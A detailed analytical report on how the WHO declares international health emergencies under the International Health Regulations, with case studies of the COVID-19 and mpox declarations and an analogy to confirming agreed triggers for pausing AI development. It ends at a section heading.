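# How long the WHO takes to declare an international health emergency, and what that suggests for confirming an AI trigger

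## How does the WHO declare an international health emergency, and who decides?

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal status that the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can give to an outbreak or other health event that threatens more than one country. The power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind nearly every state. The WHO's member states wrote the present version in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak exposed the weakness of the older rules, and amended it substantially in 2024. A group of outside experts, the Emergency Committee, advises the Director-General on each event, but the Director-General alone decides whether to declare an emergency.

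The regulations cover more than infections. They define disease by the harm it does to humans, "irrespective of origin or source", so a chemical leak or a release of radioactive material could in principle be declared a PHEIC too.

### From a local event to the Director-General

The procedure starts in the country where a health event occurs. Under Article 6 of the regulations, that state must assess the event using four questions in Annex 2: whether it has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A state that answers yes to any two must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

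Those 24 hours run from the end of the assessment, and Article 6 doesn't limit how long the assessment may take. The closest provision is in Annex 1, which requires every state to have the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed adding a 48-hour limit to Article 6 (WHO, 2023), but the text that states adopted does not include it.

Berman and Sharma (2024) argue in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* that fear of closed borders and lost trade discourages states from notifying the WHO promptly. They cite South Africa, which suffered economic and reputational losses after it detected the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus.

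Article 9 lets the WHO use reports from other sources, such as news stories, without waiting for a state to notify it, but the WHO must then ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to send a first reply and any available public health information. The WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the state declines and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. Otherwise, Article 11 restricts how widely the WHO may circulate the contents of a state's notification until the Director-General declares a PHEIC, the WHO confirms international spread, or one of a few other conditions is met.

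*Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, by Carmen Dolea, who heads the secretariat that administers the regulations, describes how WHO staff handle a report. They verify the signal, carry out a rapid risk assessment, grade the event and consider whether it needs an Emergency Committee. They now consider the need for a committee systematically, as part of the rapid risk assessment. The method is still being developed. In *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly resolution that adopted the 2024 amendments, member states asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for these decisions and to review it with them regularly.

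If the Director-General thinks a PHEIC is occurring, he or she consults the affected state. The committee then meets, the Director-General decides whether to declare one, and the WHO informs all states and then the public. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to governments on matters such as surveillance, treatment and travel. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

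### The definition and the five factors

To be a PHEIC under Article 1, an event must be extraordinary, pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and "potentially require a coordinated international response". *PHEIC*, a glossary entry by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, paraphrases the first condition as a situation that is "serious, unusual or unexpected".

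None of the three parts sets a number of cases, deaths or countries at which an event becomes a PHEIC, and two experts with the same data can reasonably disagree about whether it is "extraordinary". The regulations define a public health risk as a *likelihood* of an event that may harm people's health, and the third part requires only that the event might need a coordinated response. Read literally, the definition therefore allows a declaration before an outbreak has spread widely, so a committee that waits for proof of wide spread applies a stricter test than the one in Article 1.

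Article 12(4) lists what the Director-General must consider in deciding whether an event meets the definition:

- information from the affected state or states;
- the Annex 2 questionnaire;
- the advice of the Emergency Committee;
- scientific principles, the available scientific evidence and other relevant information;
- an assessment of the risk to human health, of the risk of international spread and of the risk of interference with international traffic.

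The list has no weights or ranking. Its last item, disruption to travel and trade, is not in the definition, and Article 12 does not specify whether it should count for or against a declaration. A Director-General who expects governments to close their borders in panic might declare early to coordinate them, or might hold back for fear of setting off the closures.

### Who sits on the committee, and what power it has

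Under Article 48, the Director-General assembles a new Emergency Committee for each event, mostly from the IHR Expert Roster, a standing list of specialists. The Director-General also appoints the people on that roster, including one at the request of each state and, where appropriate, others proposed by international organisations. The Director-General chooses committee members for their expertise and for balance between world regions, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state.

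The committees vary in size. According to Dolea's lists, the COVID-19 committee had 18 members and 12 advisers, the 2022 mpox committee had 16 members and 8 advisers, and the polio committee had 11 members and one adviser. The WHO checks for conflicts of interest before each meeting.

Article 49 governs the meetings, which may take place by telephone, video or electronic correspondence. The Director-General sends the members an agenda, information on the event and any temporary recommendations under consideration. Affected states present their views, but they may not ask to postpone a meeting to do so. The members elect their own chair and write a brief report after each meeting.

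Neither article has a rule for how the Emergency Committee reaches its view, whereas the Review Committee, a separate expert body that advises on how the regulations work, decides by majority vote under Article 51. Without such a rule, the Emergency Committee could come to seek consensus, and an official review of how the regulations functioned during COVID-19 recommended that the WHO should not require it. Dolea reports that the Emergency Committee's final report now sets out divergent opinions without naming who held them. The same review also recommended that the WHO give members sufficient time to deliberate. That recommendation is in tension with a complaint, recorded by Berman and Sharma, that the alert system is too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

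The members' view is only advice. Under Article 49(5), "The Director-General shall make the final determination on these matters." The Director-General also picks the members, calls the meeting and sets the agenda, and may disregard their advice.

### Reading Article 12 closely

The 48-hour limit often mentioned in summaries of the procedure applies to only one step, not the whole decision. Once the Director-General has formed a preliminary view that a PHEIC is occurring, the Director-General and the affected state have 48 hours to agree on whether it is. If they don't agree, the Director-General decides under Article 49, after receiving the committee's advice. The affected state can therefore disagree, but it cannot veto a declaration or hold one up indefinitely by prolonging the talks.

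Articles 48 and 49, by contrast, set no deadline for convening the committee, for its advice, or for the Director-General's decision after receiving that advice.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a local event | Affected state | None in Article 6; Annex 1 requires the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours |
| Notify the WHO | Affected state | 24 hours after the assessment |
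| Reply to a request for verification | Affected state | 24 hours |
| Verify and assess the risk | WHO staff | None |
| Agree on whether the event is a PHEIC | Director-General and affected state | 48 hours |
| Convene the committee | Director-General | None |
| Give advice | Emergency Committee | None |
| Declare or decline to declare | Director-General | None |

Every deadline in the table applies to the affected state, either alone or in its talks with the Director-General. The stages handled by the WHO and its experts have no deadlines. For polio, the committee first met on 28 and 29 April 2014, and the Director-General accepted its advice and declared the emergency on 5 May, though the regulations would have allowed a longer gap.

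If the Director-General believes that a PHEIC is occurring and the affected state agrees, Article 12(2) directs the Director-General to seek the committee's views "on appropriate temporary recommendations". It does not mention asking the committee whether the event is a PHEIC. On this reading, the Director-General and the state have already settled that question, and the committee's task is to work out what governments should do about the event. The committee would consider whether the event is a PHEIC only if the Director-General and the state disagreed.

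Other provisions suggest otherwise. Under Article 48, the Director-General may ask the committee whether an event constitutes a PHEIC, and such requests are not limited to disputes. Under Article 12(4), the Director-General must consider the committee's advice "in determining whether" an event qualifies. These provisions can be partly reconciled, because Article 12(2) covers a Director-General who has already formed a view, while one who is still undecided can consult the committee under Article 48.

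In practice, the WHO has followed the second route. Dolea gives the first part of the committee's mandate as advising the Director-General "if event is a PHEIC or not". By her count, Directors-General had convened committees for ten events by 2023 and declared seven of them emergencies. Temporary recommendations can only follow a declaration, so a committee limited to recommendations would have had nothing to do in the other three cases.

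The difference affects speed, because under Article 12(2) a Director-General and a willing state could agree within two days that an event is an emergency and leave the experts to draft the advice. In customary practice, the declaration waits until a committee has met, heard the evidence and formed an opinion on whether the event is an emergency, which is the hardest part of the problem. Whether the regulations require that wait is open to argument. The UNCTAD glossary entry treats convening a committee as a requirement for the determination, and the duty to consider the committee's advice supports that view, but the sequence in Article 12(2) can support the opposite one. The question became a practical one in May 2026, when the Director-General declared an Ebola emergency before any committee had met.

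### What the 2024 amendments changed

The amendments grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States started the process, according to *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026). The negotiations ran alongside those for a separate Pandemic Agreement, and the World Health Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives 19 September 2025 as the date of entry into force, with a further year for four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments. Eleven states, including the United States and Germany, rejected the 2024 amendments, seven of them because they first needed parliamentary approval. The older text still applies to a state as long as its rejection stands.

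The most visible novelty is the pandemic emergency, a higher category of PHEIC. The event must meet the PHEIC definition and come from a communicable disease. In addition, it must satisfy four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems there to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
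- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A new paragraph of Article 12 requires a Director-General who has determined that an event is a PHEIC to then determine whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The committee can advise on both decisions. Berman and Sharma note that a pandemic emergency follows the same rules as an ordinary PHEIC and gives the Director-General no additional sources of information.

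The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which prints the additions and deletions together, shows several smaller changes to the procedure. The Director-General must now tell states who sat on the committee and provide the evidence behind any temporary recommendations. If a state refuses the WHO's help with an assessment, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", share information with other states when the risk justifies it. References to the affected state now allow for more than one, which suits outbreaks that appear in many countries at once.

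The revision changed nothing that governs the pace of a decision. The 24-hour and 48-hour limits are the same, and the committee and the Director-General still have no deadline. Article 12(2) still refers only to temporary recommendations, so the mismatch between text and practice remains, even though the revision was an obvious chance to fix it.

The negotiators also kept the PHEIC a yes-or-no decision. Critics had long objected that a single threshold gives no warning before an event reaches it. Some experts wanted three levels, starting with a high-risk outbreak in a single country and ending with large clusters in several countries where the disease is spreading locally. A more modest proposal, the "early action alert", would have had the Director-General issue information and non-binding advice on an event short of a PHEIC. States dropped it before adoption, and Berman and Sharma link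 their reluctance to fear of reputational damage and premature trade sanctions.

Dolea, who works at the WHO, responds to the critics by pointing out that when the WHO announces a committee meeting on its information site for governments, the announcement already works as an alert. This is partly right, since health ministries are unlikely to ignore such a notice. But the notice does not include the recommendations that a declaration would bring, and the WHO posts it only after deciding to convene the committee. The pandemic emergency is a level above the PHEIC, so it does not provide the missing level below it either.

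### Measuring the delay

We can compare events using two intervals. *Recognition time* is the number of days from the first alert or notification to the WHO until the declaration. *Deliberation time* is the part of recognition time from the first committee meeting until the declaration, also counted in days.

An invented outbreak shows how to count recognition time and deliberation time. On 24 February, doctors in a provincial hospital see the first patients with an unfamiliar fever. On 3 March, the WHO picks up a local news report and asks the government to verify it. The government completes its assessment on 4 March and notifies the WHO on 5 March, within the 24 hours allowed. The Emergency Committee first meets on 20 March and does not advise a declaration. It meets again on 2 April and advises one, and the Director-General declares a PHEIC the same day. Recognition time is 30 days, from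 3 March to 2 April. The first 17 of those days pass before the committee meets, and the remaining 13, from 20 March to 2 April, are deliberation time.

The meeting of 20 March was a *deferral*, meaning a committee meeting that ends without advice to declare an emergency that the Director-General later declares. One can identify a deferral only in hindsight, and the term does not imply that the committee was wrong on the evidence it had that day. Deliberation time is zero when the declaration comes on the day of the first meeting. When the declaration comes before any meeting, as in May 2026, there is no deliberation time to count. Neither figure includes the days between 24 February and 3 March, so both understate how long the disease had been spreading. The gap is largest where a government was slow to notice the outbreak or reluctant to report it.

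A similar delay would arise in any agreement to stop developing artificial intelligence (AI) when it becomes too dangerous. An *AI trigger* is a condition, such as a measured capability or a type of incident, that the parties agree in advance should start a pause or halt of AI development once it is confirmed. *Confirmation time* is the number of days from the first sign that an AI trigger has been met until an international body formally finds that it has. That body would face much the same task as an Emergency Committee. Its experts would have to judge incomplete evidence, such as a handful of test results or the partial record of an incident. The company that built the system, or the government that hosts the company, would hold most of that evidence and would stand to lose from a positive finding, as an affected state does when it reports an outbreak. The experts would have to answer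 yes or no, knowing that a mistake could either halt valuable work around the world or leave a dangerous system running.

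## Why did the committee not recommend declaring COVID-19 an emergency on 22 and 23 January 2020?

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus advised against a declaration on 22 January 2020, and kept to that advice on 23 January, because its members were split. According to its chair, half of them wanted a declaration. The others thought it was too early, because few cases had appeared outside China and the Chinese authorities were acting forcefully. The committee met again on 30 January and advised the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to declare a PHEIC. He did so the same day.

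### From the first alert to the first meeting

Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The Panel, led by former national leaders Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, reviewed how the WHO and governments responded to the pandemic.

| Date | Event | Days since first alert |
|---|---|---|
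| 31 December 2019 | The WHO learns of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan | 0 |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information | 1 |
| 3 January | The WHO requests formal verification; Chinese officials describe 44 cases | 3 |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments | 5 |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public; Chinese officials brief the WHO again | 11 |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 13 |
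| 16 January | Chinese officials share a more complete list of cases | 16 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts announce that the virus is spreading between people | 20 |
| 20–21 January | A WHO team visits Wuhan | 20–21 |
| 22 January | The committee meets and advises against a declaration | 22 |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown; the committee keeps to its advice | 23 |
| 30 January | The committee advises a declaration and Tedros makes it | 30 |

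The WHO first learned of the outbreak from sources other than China's national government. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin, and the next morning a Chinese business publication reported on one of them. Health officials in Taiwan saw the news and emailed the WHO to ask for information. ProMED, a programme that monitors emerging diseases, posted a machine translation of the article, which the WHO's system for scanning public sources detected. That afternoon, the Wuhan commission published a bulletin on 27 cases, which staff at the WHO's office in China noticed.

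Chinese officials first briefed the WHO on 3 January, two days after its first request for information. The WHO requested verification also on 3 January, so the briefing came within the 24 hours that the regulations allow. The next briefing came eight days later.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome by 2 January, and Chinese scientists had a diagnostic test by 10 January. By mid-January, researchers abroad could study the virus's genes in detail but had little information about the patients.

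The patients mattered more in deciding whether to declare an emergency, because they could show whether the virus was spreading between people. If everyone had caught it from animals at one Wuhan market, closing the market might have ended the outbreak. On 14 January the WHO endorsed the Chinese authorities' preliminary conclusion that there was no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, according to a timeline by the French think tank Institut Montaigne (2020). On 19 January the WHO's regional office reported limited human-to-human transmission, and the next day Chinese experts confirmed it on national television and said that health workers were among the infected.

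There had been earlier signs of human-to-human transmission. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a companion volume to the Independent Panel's main report, cites two later studies that linked only 55% to 66% of the early laboratory-confirmed cases to the market. The Panel considers it very likely that people were already infecting one another in December. WHO officials had warned of the possibility throughout, but also kept reporting that they had no definitive evidence.

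The first known case outside China was a woman who had flown from Wuhan to Thailand on 8 January. Japan reported a case two or three days after Thailand did. By the time the committee met, its members knew that the virus could pass between people and that travellers had carried it across borders.

### The meeting of 22 and 23 January

The committee met by teleconference on Wednesday 22 January, from noon until 4.30 p.m. Geneva time. According to WHO's statement (2020), members "expressed divergent views" on whether the event was a PHEIC. The committee advised that day that it was not. Members did agree that the situation was urgent and suggested meeting again within days.

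On 22 January, the authorities announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and Tedros asked the committee to reconvene on 23 January to study them and the latest case figures. A week later, however, the committee wrote that its members had suggested continuing on 23 January.

The second session lasted three hours and ten minutes. Officials from China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea described the situation in their countries. The Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The WHO's statement gives the proportion of deaths as 4%, although 17 out of 557 is closer to 3%. A quarter of the confirmed cases were severe.

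The officials also reported "fourth-generation" cases in Wuhan, meaning patients at the fourth link in a chain of infection, and second-generation cases elsewhere. Clusters of cases had appeared outside Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan. The virus had spread widely in one health facility.

The committee also saw a preliminary estimate of 1.4 to 2.5 for the basic reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1, so even the lowest value implied continued growth unless control measures worked. Members still did not know the source of the virus or how widely people were passing it on.

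The committee remained divided despite the new figures. Several members thought it was still too early to declare a PHEIC, "given its restrictive and binary nature". The statement refers to the divergent views and then turns to recommendations, without a separate finding that the outbreak fell short of a PHEIC on the second day. Only the following week's statement makes clear that the committee had reached the same conclusion on both days.

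The committee offered to meet again in about ten days, or earlier if Tedros thought it necessary. It also urged the WHO to send an international mission to China and to consider an intermediate level of alert.

### How the members divided

Didier Houssin, the French professor who chaired the committee, described the split to journalists in Geneva on the night of 23 January. As Down To Earth (2020), an Indian environmental magazine, reported, he called the members "sharply divided". Half of them favoured a declaration because cases were increasing and because of how the outbreak was developing. The others thought it was too early, since there were few cases outside China and the Chinese authorities' efforts were going in the right direction. (The magazine also reported 14 hours of discussion, but the times in the WHO's statement add up to seven hours and forty minutes.)

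The small number of cases abroad is a weak reason under Article 1, which concerns the *risk* of international spread. A low count matters only if it suggests that the virus is unlikely to spread much further, and the committee evidently did not believe that it was. In its advice of 23 January, it told countries to expect more exported cases, which might appear anywhere, and to prepare to contain them. Tedros said at the same press conference that the WHO rated the risk as very high in China and high regionally and globally, but that the outbreak "has not yet become a global health emergency".

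China's efforts were a better reason not to declare an emergency. If the authorities could have stopped the outbreak at its source, other countries might have needed little coordination. In February a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts judged that the lockdown and other measures had rapidly reduced transmission in China, so the members who had confidence in those measures were partly right.

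However, no one could have known this on 23 January. The lockdown had only just begun, and a senior WHO official had told the Associated Press that such a measure was unheard of and that he was unsure it would work. The lockdown also came late for the rest of the world, because people had already been travelling widely within China and abroad, with few restrictions on leaving Wuhan.

PreventionWeb's *WHO's decision to not declare a global public health emergency explained*, written soon after the decision, gave another argument for waiting. It argued that countries were already coordinating their response without a declaration, and that China had reported the outbreak quickly and shared its information. On this view, declaring a PHEIC serves to start cooperation and adds little once cooperation is under way. But Article 1 requires only that an event might need a coordinated response. If anything,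 that countries had already begun one is evidence that this condition was met.

The words "restrictive and binary" are harder to interpret. "Binary" clearly refers to the choice between a PHEIC and no PHEIC. The committee did not explain "restrictive", which could refer to the narrowness of the criteria or to the restrictions that governments impose after a declaration. An article in the NZ Herald supports the second reading, arguing that the decision is "unavoidably political" because governments often respond to a PHEIC by panicking and closing borders against the WHO's advice. A member who feared this could accept that the outbreak met the definition and still oppose a declaration, believing it would do more harm than good.

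The health security specialist Rebecca Katz and the lawyers Lawrence Gostin and Alexandra Phelan objected to the decision immediately in *Georgetown Global Health Experts Weigh in on WHO Decision to Not Declare PHEIC* (2020), a news release that Georgetown University issued on 23 January. So about half the committee and several prominent outside experts supported declaring an emergency at once, without the benefit of hindsight.

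The committee had no voting rule, so its even split had the same effect as a vote against declaring an emergency. Majority voting would not have changed this if the committee was as evenly divided as Houssin described. Tedros could still have declared a PHEIC on his own authority, but he followed the committee's advice.

### What had changed by 30 January

The committee held its second meeting on the afternoon of 30 January. This time, its members agreed that the outbreak met the criteria. The case figures in the table come from the two WHO statements.

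| | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | 17 | 170 |
| Severe cases, as a share of confirmed cases | 25% | 18% |
| Countries outside China with cases | 4 listed by the WHO | 18 |
| Countries outside China with human-to-human transmission | None mentioned | 3 |

Confirmed cases in China had increased almost fourteenfold in seven days, a doubling time of less than two days. The virus was probably not spreading that fast. The Independent Panel notes that there were many more infections than the official counts recorded, and some of the increase must have come from doctors finding and testing people who were already ill. The counts also depended on when they were made. For the day of the Wuhan lockdown, the Panel gives 581 cases in one volume and 830 in the other.

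The evidence from other countries was more informative. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports 83 cases in 18 other countries, though the Independent Panel later put the number at 98. Seven of the 83 patients had not travelled to China, so people were already infecting one another elsewhere, and even strict measures in Wuhan could not stop that spread. This greatly weakened the argument that there were few cases abroad, and it also weakened the argument that China's efforts might be enough.

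Houssin's explanation fits these figures. He told reporters that the committee changed its advice partly because cases in China were rising and more countries were affected, according to Caixin Global's *How the WHO's Global Health Emergency Decision Unfolded* (2020). The committee gave the same two reasons for holding the second meeting.

The committee learned little new about the virus from this evidence, however. It already knew on 23 January that the virus spread between people, and its estimate of R0 implied further growth. It had also told countries to expect exported cases. The data on severity looked, if anything, slightly less alarming on 30 January, although many patients had fallen ill too recently for their outcomes to be known. In the extra week, members mainly got confirmation of the spread they had expected. This was decisive for those who wanted to see the virus spreading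 abroad before they supported a declaration, but those who read Article 1 as a test of risk did not need it.

Other changes that week were political. Between the two meetings, Tedros travelled to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping. *Coronavirus* (Clift, 2020), a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that the committee changed its advice after this trip, and the Independent Panel writes that the committee met again when Tedros returned. By then, China had agreed to work with other countries that needed its support, and the WHO was preparing the mission that the committee had requested.

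The committee's statement of 30 January contains a good deal of diplomatic language. Members praised the Chinese government's transparency and the commitment of its "very highest levels". They asked people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". None of this affects whether the outbreak met the definition, but it may have made the declaration easier for the Chinese government to accept.

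It is not clear whether the trip affected the timing. Tedros may have waited to declare an emergency until he had spoken to Xi, but the committee met seven days after 23 January, sooner than the ten days or so it had proposed. The spread of the virus is enough to explain why the doubtful members changed their minds. We cannot tell from the order of events alone whether Tedros would have called them back even earlier if he had not gone to Beijing.

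The dates in *IHR emergency committees*, WHO's list of past committees, give a deliberation time of 8 days, from 22 to 30 January. Recognition time was 30 days, counted from the first alert on 31 December, and 22 of those days had passed before the committee met. If Tedros had declared the emergency on the first day of the meeting, he would have cut recognition time by a little over a quarter.

### What the official reviews concluded

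In its main report, the Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*, a news report on the Panel's findings, says the WHO could have declared the emergency that day but waited eight more days.

The Panel's reasoning has a gap. Just before giving its view, the Panel lists the four questions in Annex 2, but those determine only whether a state must notify the WHO. A PHEIC must meet the separate definition in Article 1. The Panel's conclusion is still persuasive under that definition. By 22 January, a previously unknown virus was spreading between people, travellers had taken it to several countries, and governments needed to coordinate their testing and surveillance. People could honestly disagree only about whether the event was "extraordinary".

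The Panel criticized the regulations at least as much as the people who applied them. It called the regulations "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action, and in its summary it judged the procedures for notification and declaration "much too slow". It also argued that the WHO should have applied the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger without waiting for proof. It proposed that health authorities assume sustained human-to-human transmission of any new virus that causes respiratory infections, unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise.

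This presumption would have mattered most before the committee met on 22 January 2020, because by then the Chinese authorities had already confirmed that the virus spread between people. The WHO spent nearly three weeks looking for evidence of human-to-human transmission. If it had presumed such transmission from the start, Tedros would have had grounds to call the committee in the first half of January.

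In its companion volume, the Independent Panel also warned against judging the participants too harshly, writing that calling the right decision "obvious" in retrospect ignores how hard it is to decide anything when a new disease emerges. An earlier declaration might also have achieved little. Clark said that "we might still have ended up in the same place", since most governments did not react strongly to the declaration of 30 January.

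A second official review came from the IHR Review Committee. Tedros sent its report on the COVID-19 response to the World Health Assembly on 30 April 2021 (WHO, 2021). The Review Committee advised the WHO not to require consensus and to give members enough time to deliberate.

Neither recommendation would clearly have led to an earlier declaration. Dropping the expectation of consensus helps when a large majority is in favour and a few members object, but Houssin described an even split. A longer discussion on 22 January might have persuaded some of the doubters. It might equally have strengthened their wish to wait for more data, since the second session brought new figures without changing the outcome. A rule specifying how likely international spread had to be before members advised a declaration would have addressed their disagreement more directly.

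### Did the members lack evidence that China had not shared?

A common defence of the committee, which some evidence supports, is that it could not judge the outbreak properly because China had withheld information. Down To Earth reported that when the WHO official Mike Ryan was asked on 23 January whether China had shared the epidemic curve, he replied, "It was shared only yesterday". An epidemic curve shows how many people fell ill on each date, and is one of the most basic tools for working out how fast a disease is spreading. So the WHO received China's curve on 22 January, the day of the committee's first session and more than three weeks after the first alert.

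The Independent Panel likewise found that information about cases and their characteristics "was not available quickly enough". It partly blamed the regulations, which require states to share information but are too vague about some of what they must share.

One committee member, John Mackenzie, an emeritus professor at Curtin University in Australia, went further and alleged in an interview with the *Financial Times* that Chinese officials had tried to hide cases early in the outbreak. When journalists asked Tedros about this, he answered, "I cannot say they hid or they didn't", according to Devex's *Tedros addresses criticism against China coronavirus response*. His caution is consistent with Institut Montaigne's complaint that he had a clear bias towards accepting Chinese statements at face value, which it blamed for delays in the international response.

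These claims conflict with the committee's praise for China's transparency on 30 January, but both can be partly true. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence quickly, while officials were slow to provide detailed information about patients. The praise also had a diplomatic purpose, because the WHO still needed China to admit its mission and share more data. It is therefore weak evidence of what members thought in private, and Mackenzie's interview suggests that at least one of them disagreed with it.

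Missing data explains the 22 days before the first meeting better than the 8 days after it. Without good information about patients, the WHO was slow to establish that the virus spread between people, so it had less reason to call a committee. By 23 January, members had case counts, evidence of several generations of infection and an estimate of R0. Half of them thought this was enough to declare an emergency, and the others, who had the same evidence, wanted more proof.

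Better data could still have changed the result. Far more people were infected than the 557 the committee knew about, and a larger outbreak in Wuhan would have meant more infected travellers. Members who were reassured by the small number of cases abroad might have been less so had they known how large the outbreak was. The committee was so evenly divided that only a few of them would have had to change their minds to produce a majority for a declaration on 23 January.

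## How were the two mpox emergencies of 2022 and 2024 declared?

Tedros declared a PHEIC over mpox on 23 July 2022 without the Emergency Committee's support, two days after its members had leaned against a declaration by nine to six. He declared another on 14 August 2024, the same day a new committee unanimously advised it.

Mpox, formerly known as monkeypox, is a viral disease related to smallpox that typically causes a fever and a painful rash. People catch it from infected animals or through close physical contact with each other. The virus has two main branches, clade I (formerly the Congo Basin clade) and clade II (formerly the West African clade). On 16 May 2022, WHO (2022) estimated that clade I killed up to 10% of patients and clade II about 1%. Five days later, another WHO (2022) notice gave 10.6% and 3.6%. The milder clade II caused the 2022 outbreak, while a new strain of clade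 I was one of the main reasons for the 2024 declaration.

### The 2022 outbreak and the first meeting

On 7 May 2022, the United Kingdom notified the WHO of an mpox case that a laboratory had confirmed the day before, in a traveller who had just returned from Nigeria. The WHO saw little danger of further spread in Britain, because doctors had isolated the patient immediately. All seven earlier British cases had also involved travel to or from Nigeria.

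On 13 May the WHO learned of three more cases, two of them confirmed, in a single British household. By 15 May there were another four, among men who had gone to sexual health clinics with a rash. WHO's *Monkeypox* (2022) reported that investigators had not yet confirmed a source for these infections. ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, reported in its *Epidemiological update* (2022) that the household had no connection with the traveller. By 21 May, 12 countries where the virus does not normally circulate had reported 92 confirmed cases.

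Tedros convened the committee on 23 June, when the count had reached 3,040 cases in 47 countries. Members met for five hours and advised against a declaration "by consensus", although a few disagreed. Tedros accepted the advice. PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022), which reproduces the WHO's account of the meeting, describes the evidence they considered. Cases seemed to be levelling off or falling in some of the countries affected first. There had been one death and few hospital admissions. Preliminary research put R0 at 0.8 overall, which is too low to sustain an outbreak, but above 1 among men who have sex with men, who made up most of the patients. Members did not know exactly how the virus was spreading or how long patients stayed infectious, and they thought it too early to judge whether control measures were working.

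The committee advised that the outbreak was not an emergency in the legal sense, even though its members unanimously acknowledged "the emergency nature of the event". Members also agreed that many aspects of the outbreak were unusual and that the response required international collaboration, and the virus had clearly crossed borders. Those three points come close to satisfying the three parts of Article 1.

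The committee improved on January 2020 by listing specific changes, any one of which would be enough to prompt a reassessment. These included faster growth in cases over the next 21 days, spread to more countries, more severe illness, more cases among children or pregnant women, and mutations that made the virus more dangerous. But the committee didn't say how large a change had to be, or which changes would justify a declaration.

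The WHO soon indicated that it wanted a second meeting, as *WHO monkeypox emergency committee to reconvene ‘as soon as possible’* (Prater, 2022) reported on 29 June. The committee met 22 days later.

### The divided meeting of 21 July

The second meeting lasted seven hours, and 15 of the 16 members attended. By then the WHO had counted 14,533 cases in 72 countries and five deaths. The increase from the June figure implies that cases doubled about every 12 days. The estimate is rough because the July count started in January and the June count in May.

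Members reviewed the changes they had listed in June, now divided into nine points. They found a significant change in two: more countries had reported their first cases, and cases had increased in parts of West and Central Africa. Overall growth had risen slightly, and the illness was generally no more severe. Under the June advice, this was enough for a reassessment, but the findings included evidence both for and against declaring an emergency.

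The report of the meeting from WHO (2022) lists the arguments without naming who made them. The main ones were these:

| Issue | Members in favour | Members against |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | The outbreak meets all three parts of Article 1 | No direct reply listed |
| Trend | Cases are rising in more countries, and the counts are probably too low | Growth is not exponential in the 12 worst-affected countries, and some show early signs of decline |
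| People affected | Cases in children and pregnant women recall the early HIV pandemic | Few cases occur outside one group, so targeted measures could stop the outbreak |
| Severity | The disease causes significant illness, and its symptoms have changed | The disease is mild in most patients |
| Stigma | Governments should address it, and it should not prevent a declaration | A declaration could make it worse, especially where homosexuality is a crime |
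| Effect on the response | A declaration would bring attention, money and fairer access to vaccines | WHO alerts have already prompted action, and a declaration would create needless demand for vaccines |

The opponents also pointed out that the WHO still rated the risk as "moderate" for the world and "high" for Europe, as it had in June.

Several of these arguments concern what a declaration would do, rather than whether the outbreak met the definition. Article 12(4) does not list a declaration's effects as something to consider, unless they count as "other relevant information". The opponents' points about low severity and slowing growth are relevant to whether the event was "extraordinary", but the evidence for a slowdown was weak. For instance, Spanish officials told the committee that cases had been falling for several weeks, but according to the report, their data were probably incomplete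 because of reporting delays.

Stigma was the more serious objection. A man who fears that a diagnosis will expose him as gay may avoid a clinic, and his contacts then go untraced. A declaration that increased this fear could help the virus spread. However, the members had no data on how a declaration would affect people's willingness to seek care. Leaders of gay and transgender communities in several countries had urged health authorities to use every available tool, while communities elsewhere reportedly thought a PHEIC would make it harder to reduce stigma.

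### How many members were on each side

Neither report gives a count, but Tedros gave one at his press conference on 23 July. He told the journalist Helen Branswell that the split had been 11 against and three in favour in June, and nine against and six in favour in July (transcript in WHO, 2022). The July total of 15 matches the attendance in the WHO's report.

Tedros insisted that these were not votes, because in his view a vote would imply that the committee decides. The chair goes round the table to hear members' views, which Tedros called a *tour de table*.

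In June, 11 of the committee's 14 members (79%) opposed a declaration, and the committee recorded a consensus. In July, nine of 15 (60%) were opposed, and the committee recorded no consensus. The regulations do not specify how much agreement counts as consensus. Had the committee described the July result as majority advice against a PHEIC, Tedros would have had to explain why he was rejecting that advice. Because it reported no consensus, he could present himself as settling a question that the experts had left open.

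### Why Tedros declared the emergency anyway

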